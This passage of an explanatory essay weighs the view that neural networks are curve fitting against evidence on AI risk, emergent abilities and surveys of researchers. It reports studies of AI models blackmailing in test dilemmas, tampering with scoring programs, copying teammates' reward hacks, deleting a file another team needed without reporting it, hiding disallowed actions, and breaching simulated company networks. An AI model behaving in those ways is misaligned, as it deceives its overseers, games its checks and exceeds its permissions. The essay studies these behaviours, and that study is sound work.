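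*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the new training eroding the model's earlier safety training. Researchers at OpenAI gave a different explanation in 2025. They found a pattern of activity in the model that corresponds to a toxic character, and could make the model misbehave more or less by strengthening or weakening that pattern. On this account, the model has read about many kinds of people, and training on insecure code makes it more likely to answer as one of the bad ones. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

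The educational examples seem to fit the second explanation better, because their code was just as flawed but did not imply a bad character. But the two explanations may overlap, since safety training is partly what makes a model answer as a helpful character. Both trace the change to the training data, without requiring the model to have had a hidden goal before Betley's team trained it.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

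Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put a model in a fictional ethical dilemma, where doing something clearly wrong would help it achieve its assigned goal. Models from several companies have sometimes acted against their overseers in such tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that models have also taken unwanted actions against real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

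Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the tests. They then tried examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values. Finally, they tried examples of a different kind, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These are the average results on three tests:

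| Additional training | Training text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations close to the tests. Its quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, and without this last step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

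Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments even though the stories were not about blackmail. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model instead had to act on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned about AIs from general text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name.

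Behaviour in these experiments depended heavily on the training data, which fits the tool view. But an engineer who chose examples by how closely they resembled the test would have chosen the wrong ones. The results are also evidence against any claim that bad behaviour inevitably survives attempts to train it away. Yudkowsky had the more specific worry that training corrects the behaviour it tests, but a model may still behave badly in other situations.

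The direct training had that weakness, since it lowered scores on the tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Models trained on the advice also did better in the audits. Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

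Seven months later, Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account fits the failure of the direct training better than the success of the advice, which is a reason not to treat that success as typical.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents knew which fault they were trying to fix and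 had a benchmark to measure it, whereas Lindsey's concern is partly about behaviour that nobody thought to test.

Even people who worry about learned goals mostly agree that current models usually behave well. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Good behaviour today is therefore consistent with the worry about learned goals.

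### Why some agents cheat more than others

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents based on different models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

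The rates for these seven models come from Gray Swan's site, Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
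| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. All of these models are fitted networks, so that can't explain the gap either. The cause must be something that differs between models, even among the three from Google.

Training choices are the most likely explanation. Developers choose which tasks to reward, how carefully to check the results and how much safety training to add. But the table doesn't separate the effects of these choices from the effects of ability. A model that can do a task as intended may be less likely to take a shortcut, and the models with the lowest rates are also among the most capable. The Anthropic experiments are better evidence that training matters, because Kutasov and colleagues started with the same model each time and changed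 only the data.

Cheating may instead be so widespread because of what the networks have in common, since reinforcement learning also rewards shortcuts that graders miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's tests of models' abilities. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. The same two companies' newer models do best on Gray Swan's test. So the training method seems to create a tendency to cheat, which developers can reduce a great deal but have not shown they can remove.

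Someone who thinks of networks as tools would expect models to differ widely, because developers fit them to different data and scores. Christiano's argument about training for high scores implies that cheating will be common when graders are careless. The evidence here fits both predictions, but it counts against the stronger claim that all capable networks will cheat at a high rate, and against the assumption that a tool does only what its user directs.

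A low rate may not carry over to other situations, however. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a developer could still train on similar tasks. Such training can improve a score much more than it improves behaviour elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. InternetUA also cites an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This resembles the result with insecure code, except that the models learned the narrow bad behaviour through reinforcement learning.

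How often agents cheat also depends on what they see while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their work. When Vaid told them that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that followed still cheated.

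The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results support Davis's picture of a network more than the picture of an agent with stable aims. If each model had a fixed wish to cheat, a teammate's example should not matter this much. The models seem to behave more like functions whose output depends heavily on the text they receive, including text that shows what other agents do and what the graders accept. A company that plans to use hundreds of agents together therefore can't rely on a cheating rate measured with one agent working alone.

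## Whether smooth curves produce sudden capabilities

To judge risk, an engineer has to assess how current models behave and guess what the next one will be able to do. Curve fitting seems to help, because developers can predict how far the loss will fall when they use more computing power. Many people infer that abilities, and therefore dangers, will also arrive gradually.

### A curve fitted to the losses

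Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss on new text. If developers pick the best model size for their computing power C, and have enough data, the loss is approximately:

loss = (310,000,000 / C)^0.05

C is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at 1 petaflop-day, 2.37 at 10, 2.11 at 100 and 1.88 at 1,000, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. Formulas like this, called scaling laws, let a developer estimate the loss of an expensive model from the losses of cheaper ones.

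A scaling law is itself a fitted curve, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Kaplan and colleagues chose the line's height and slope to match their results, much as the line through the four points was fitted by least squares. Like other fitted curves, a scaling law can fail far from the data. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why their law held, and they calculated that it would break down by roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, where it predicted a lower loss than the amount of training text would allow.

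Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smoothly falling loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be steady without indicating which technologies people will invent. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a new skill may barely affect it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00005.

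### Abilities that appeared abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Here are some of their examples:

| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
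|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully on a test designed to trip models up | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

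In the last example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded without those changes, mainly because it was much larger.

Sudden capabilities depended on more than model size. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another model, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better data might be part of the reason. They also warned that risks could emerge in the same way, including inadvertent deception, which might appear only in future models.

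### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. It gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | All ten right |
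|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model that improves steadily when researchers count correct steps shows almost no progress and then a steep rise when they give credit only for perfect answers. A small test makes the rise look even steeper, because a model with 50% accuracy per step has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 ten-step questions.

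Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the apparent jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

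Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that the loss was improving while the scores were still flat. But they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because some occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer thought this criticism could perhaps end the concern about large, unpredictable models with emergent capabilities.

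### When the strict score is the one that matters

Changing the score makes a curve smoother without changing what the model can do. For many harms, a strict score that credits only complete success is also the right one. A burglar who gets through nine of ten locks has stolen nothing, and a company may not notice a network attack that fails at the last step. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute also depends on what a score means for mastery of the task.

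If accuracy per step improves smoothly, an engineer could in principle forecast the jump by predicting p and raising it to the tenth power. But small errors in predicting p become large errors in the predicted chance of completing the task. If the engineer expects an accuracy of 0.90 and could be wrong by 0.05 either way, that chance could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The Last Ones, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows the same pattern. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A chain in which each step succeeds 96.3% of the time and the first failure ends the attempt would give roughly similar results, finishing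 30% of the time and completing 18 steps on average.

A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts, which would require a 98.4% success rate on each step. Ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely, but an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete break-ins.

Real agents can also detect a mistake and try again. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 detects every failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success, its per-step accuracy rises to 0.96. It then finishes a ten-step task 66% of the time instead of 11%. If the code around the network does the checking, the network's loss doesn't change.

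### Predicting abilities from the loss

Zhao treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives a change of score, prompt and test data. At least one well-known case survives a change of score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same collection of text. Models with the same loss got about the same results on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, results improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions or mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then gradually improved. (The figure depends on the text and the way it is divided into tokens, so it isn't comparable with the losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured.)

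On the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability a model gave the right option. Although this score has no cut-off, it too began to improve only once the loss fell to about 2.2. A third score improved earlier, but they argued that this didn't necessarily mean the model was getting better at the task. The curve for the first two scores is shaped like a ReLU, flat up to a point and then rising. An engineer who saw only the flat part could not tell whether or where it would bend.

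*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another kind of abruptness in small networks that learn addition. Among networks that differed only in their random starting values, scores on numbers of unfamiliar length fell into separate groups, even when the scoring was continuous. An engineer could at most forecast a training run's chance of success. The clock-arithmetic network also improved abruptly, long after it had memorized its training examples.

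Other research is more encouraging for forecasters. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) looked at tests on which small models score close to zero, including mathematics and programming. It measured how much probability the models gave to a known correct answer, rather than marking the answers they produced. This probability kept rising while the ordinary scores stayed close to zero, and results for models of different sizes, trained in different ways, fell on a single curve. Some of the improvement may come from predicting the ordinary words in an answer, so the probability is more useful as an early warning than as a measure of skill. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a version of the loss and benchmark scores across 31 models.

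Forecasts for single tasks are much less reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the research, cites a 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. It also reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody knows in advance what those abilities will be. Training data are rarely the same across competing companies, or across one company's successive models.

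The loss in these studies also comes from next-token training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can substantially change a model's performance even when the computing power used for next-token training stays the same. Developers now use much of this later training to make models better agents, so a scaling law for next-token loss omits some of the changes that matter most for risk.

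### Predicting abilities from earlier scores

Engineers can also fit a curve directly to the task results of successive models, without using the loss. AISI does this for cybersecurity tasks, which it ranks by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models then substantially exceeded both trends, and it describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

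Measurements have become unreliable for the best models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number robust. AISI had a related problem because the newest models almost always succeeded at its longest tasks, which took an expert up to 12 hours.

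### The UK's hardest simulated network

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest test so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault.

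The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without being told how. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organizations. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

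These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies. They don't explain the difference between the models, unless GPT-5.6 Sol was somehow less able to use the extra access.

The same improvement looks smaller under other scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. On Irregular's test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

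Schaeffer and colleagues would expect this, because a large but uneven improvement can look like a leap from never succeeding to always succeeding on a long task that gives no credit for partial success. Zero Energy doesn't test the claim by Wei and colleagues that size alone brings new abilities, since the models may also differ in their data and later training. The models' abilities may also have changed in kind. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. But those networks were weakly defended, so models had less need for original research.

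*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". AISI had already seen models exceed its fitted trends that year, but it still underestimated the next models.

### What the engineer will forecast well, and what they will miss

An engineer who trusts smooth curves can accurately predict the loss of a somewhat larger model trained the same way, and can predict its average score over many tests fairly well. In early 2026, such an engineer would have correctly expected models to become much better at hacking within the year. Someone who thinks abilities appear without warning would have had less reason to expect this, and would have overlooked gradual progress that researchers could measure.

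The same engineer is likely to be wrong about when a model will first complete a particular long task. The date can't be read from the loss, and even a good estimate of accuracy per step leaves a wide range of possible dates. The engineer will also miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. For example, measuring the probability of a correct answer requires someone to have written that answer down.

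This matters most to someone who expects gradual progress to leave time for a response. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model can complete a dangerous ten-step task half the time. If the error rate per step halves with each new model, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the success rate rises from 11% to 35% to 60%, and the company acts only after the third model is finished. If it had set the threshold at an average of eight correct steps instead, it would have acted after the first model. Counting correct steps requires a list of them. AISI had one for The Last Ones, but there was none for Zero Energy because it had no planned route in.

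## What surveys and interviews of practitioners show

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments and published arguments. Surveys also reach practitioners who have produced neither. But nobody seems to have asked a large group of them whether neural networks are "just curve fitting", or compared the answers with how dangerous they think AI is, so the survey evidence is indirect. Researchers have asked about related beliefs, such as whether language models can understand language and whether future AI will have goals of its own, and a few respondents have volunteered the curve-fitting view in their own words.

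### Beliefs close to the framing

The survey question closest to the curve-fitting framing comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The paper surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models came from, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. In the survey, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 67% agreed when the model could also learn from images or sensors. Anyone who thinks text-only models can only ever be stochastic parrots would have to disagree with the first statement. Respondents used their own definitions of "understand", so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

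Only 25% of respondents agreed that better data and more accurate models could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems of current machine learning, a view close to the idea that a model's faults are faults in its data. On average, they had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. They overestimated belief in scale even more, guessing that 47% would expect larger versions of existing methods to solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17% did. Claims that "most engineers" hold the curve-fitting view usually rest on impressions like these, so they deserve some suspicion.

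In the same survey, 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected to the wording, commenting that AI systems have no agency to make decisions because every "decision" goes back to people's choices about training data, design, testing and use. This is close to Davis's position, but Michael and colleagues don't report how many respondents held it. Others would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war.

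Doubts about current methods are more common. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. This is the survey result closest to the argument from limits, but people who doubt current methods don't necessarily think AI is safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI's report, criticized the "vast investments in scaling" and is also one of the best-known researchers warning that people may lose control of advanced AI.

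The NLP researchers' answers are consistent with this. Michael and colleagues looked for sets of answers that tended to occur together. One set, which they labelled "deep learning pessimism", combined a low opinion of much current research with the belief that an AI catastrophe is plausible. This pattern explained only 5.2% of the variation in the answers, so the tendency is weak, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if a low opinion of the technology generally reassured people. People who saw recent progress as a step towards AGI were also more likely to find a catastrophe plausible.

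The plainest statements of the curve-fitting view come from a later and much larger survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed responses collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 of them wrote an answer. One respondent worried that people fail to see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." The two seem to have much the same idea of what AI is, but only the first worried about people misunderstanding it. A third dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about how people use far stupider systems for their own benefit.

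O'Donovan and colleagues give one example for each category of answer, so these quotations don't show how many people think this way. The first comes from the 5.4% of answers about public misunderstanding of AI. The second comes from the 1.4% of people who said they had no worries.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked 671 of them how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Davis had a similar suspicion about people who worry without having read a textbook. But the researchers didn't dismiss the risks themselves, since 70% of those asked about safety research wanted society to give it more priority.

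### Why researchers rejected the alignment argument

Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, finding 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through recommendations. Unlike a multiple-choice survey, interviews can bring out people's reasons.

Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Such wishes are hard to turn into mathematics. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will therefore pursue something slightly different from what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 people who responded called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both.

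People who rejected the argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch faults before anyone used the system. Some thought the designers would not choose an objective with dangerous consequences. Others pointed out that humans also have conflicting aims, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. None of the common reasons was that neural networks are only statistics. But several assume that engineers decide what a system pursues and will notice when it goes wrong, as people who compare AI with ordinary software also tend to assume.

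Gates also asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, which is the main idea of instrumental convergence. Opinion was again split, and the most common objections were that nobody would design a loss function with that effect and that people or other AI systems would supervise these systems.

The first objection doesn't address Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a network may learn the wrong aim even from a well-chosen loss. But the chief executive example concerned a badly specified objective, as in Wiener's bottle factory, so an interviewee who rejected the example may never have considered learned goals.

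The answers also varied by field, though this depends on how the analysts assigned people to fields. They first grouped people by how they described their work in the interview. On that basis, more than half of those in computer vision and language processing never called the alignment argument valid, while over 60% of those in reinforcement learning and robotics did. This may be because, in 2022, vision and language researchers mostly fitted networks to fixed datasets, whereas reinforcement learning researchers regularly watched agents find unwanted ways to score.

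The analysts then reclassified people using their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the new labels did not closely match the old ones. Acceptance of the curve-fitting argument was still low in vision and language. In deep learning, the field closest to the argument's subject, fewer than half had accepted it under the first classification, but 65% of the 26 people with that label did under the second, which the analysts trusted more. Acceptance under the second classification was above 80% among people working on statistical inference, who presumably know very well what fitting a model involves.

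The groups are small, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories, with only partial checking. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested. The low acceptance in vision and language holds when the labels change, so it is the most reliable of these comparisons, but it is four years old, and language researchers now use reinforcement learning too.

People who accepted the alignment argument were also quite likely to think humanity would eventually build AGI. Overall, 75% of interviewees thought so at some point. Those who thought it would never happen most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Seventeen people said they were more worried about misuse than about an AI with the wrong aims.

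### Tools and agents in one small survey

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to measuring the tool view directly. Field took common objections from 42 of the interview transcripts, turned them into nine statements, and asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed. These are the results for five of the statements. The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

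| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
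| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, whose holders expect AI to have self-preservation drives and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

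The correlations don't establish that people hold the two distinct worldviews Field describes, because statements can also correlate when people are spread along a line from one view to the other, with many in the middle. The average answer to the first statement was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. People in industry leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will have no goals of their own and that AIs will develop self-preservation drives. Either the group was divided or some of its members agreed with both statements, which wouldn't be surprising from busy people who had not thought much about the question.

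People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned about the risks. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others, a gap of about three people. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking people overstate the risks was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

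Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, though the correlations could have other explanations. The earlier interviews are also a reason not to put much weight on vocabulary, because people who had heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument for it, and 30 of the 55 who accepted it had not heard of alignment before.

One of Field's other terms, "empirical risk minimization", is a formal name for curve fitting. Of all respondents, 43% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, as had 26% of academics. Some people evidently fit functions professionally without thinking about it in those terms. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts like this one, which fits Davis's suspicion a little.

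About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research. The job percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example) and the industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, so there were probably 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry. If three of those 14 had disagreed with the tool statement instead of agreeing, the gap between industry and academia would have disappeared.

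The abstract also says that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 16% knew a little about it. The gap in knowledge is therefore much smaller than the abstract suggests.

### Whether the arguments changed anyone's mind

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts. Three were a piece by Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right aims, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies. The fourth, a WIRED news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, served as a comparison.

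Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but it is at least as likely that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small, only a large change would be statistically significant. The reading was also meant to take less than five minutes, which is little time to reconsider a view of one's own discipline.

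Some respondents explained what had put them off. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, noting that Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller transistors, would eventually predict impossibly small ones. This reader applied a lesson of curve fitting to the forecast instead of the network. The objection is a fair reason to be uncertain about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that progress will stop soon.

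Conversation seems to have had more effect. Five to six months after their interviews with Gates, 51% of the participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Participants reported these effects to the interviewer, and there was no comparison group, so politeness may have raised the figures. The figures still suggest that many of these researchers had not made up their minds. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might.

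### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known numbers come from Grace and colleagues, who asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They gave different wordings to different people at random:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
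| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one of these questions, so the contradiction is between different people's answers. The same thing happened in the 2022 version of the survey. Mentioning loss of control apparently made some people consider a possibility they would otherwise have overlooked or discounted.

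Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of this happening by fixed dates put it 34 years away.

Several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to some that asked respondents to assume someone will build a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others noted that AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, had received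 funding from organizations concerned about existential risk. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

The results don't support the more specific complaints. One question did ask people to assume that such a machine will exist and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, lower than any average in the table, though none of the three questions in the table included that assumption. Van Erven's complaint is a reasonable point about method, but the wording that mentioned a mechanism produced the highest numbers. Dietterich's more general doubt, that most respondents had not analysed the risk carefully, is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

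In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take another 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, but it was doing so by 2026. They underestimated the technology, so this forecast doesn't support the idea that researchers exaggerate what AI can do. It also doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

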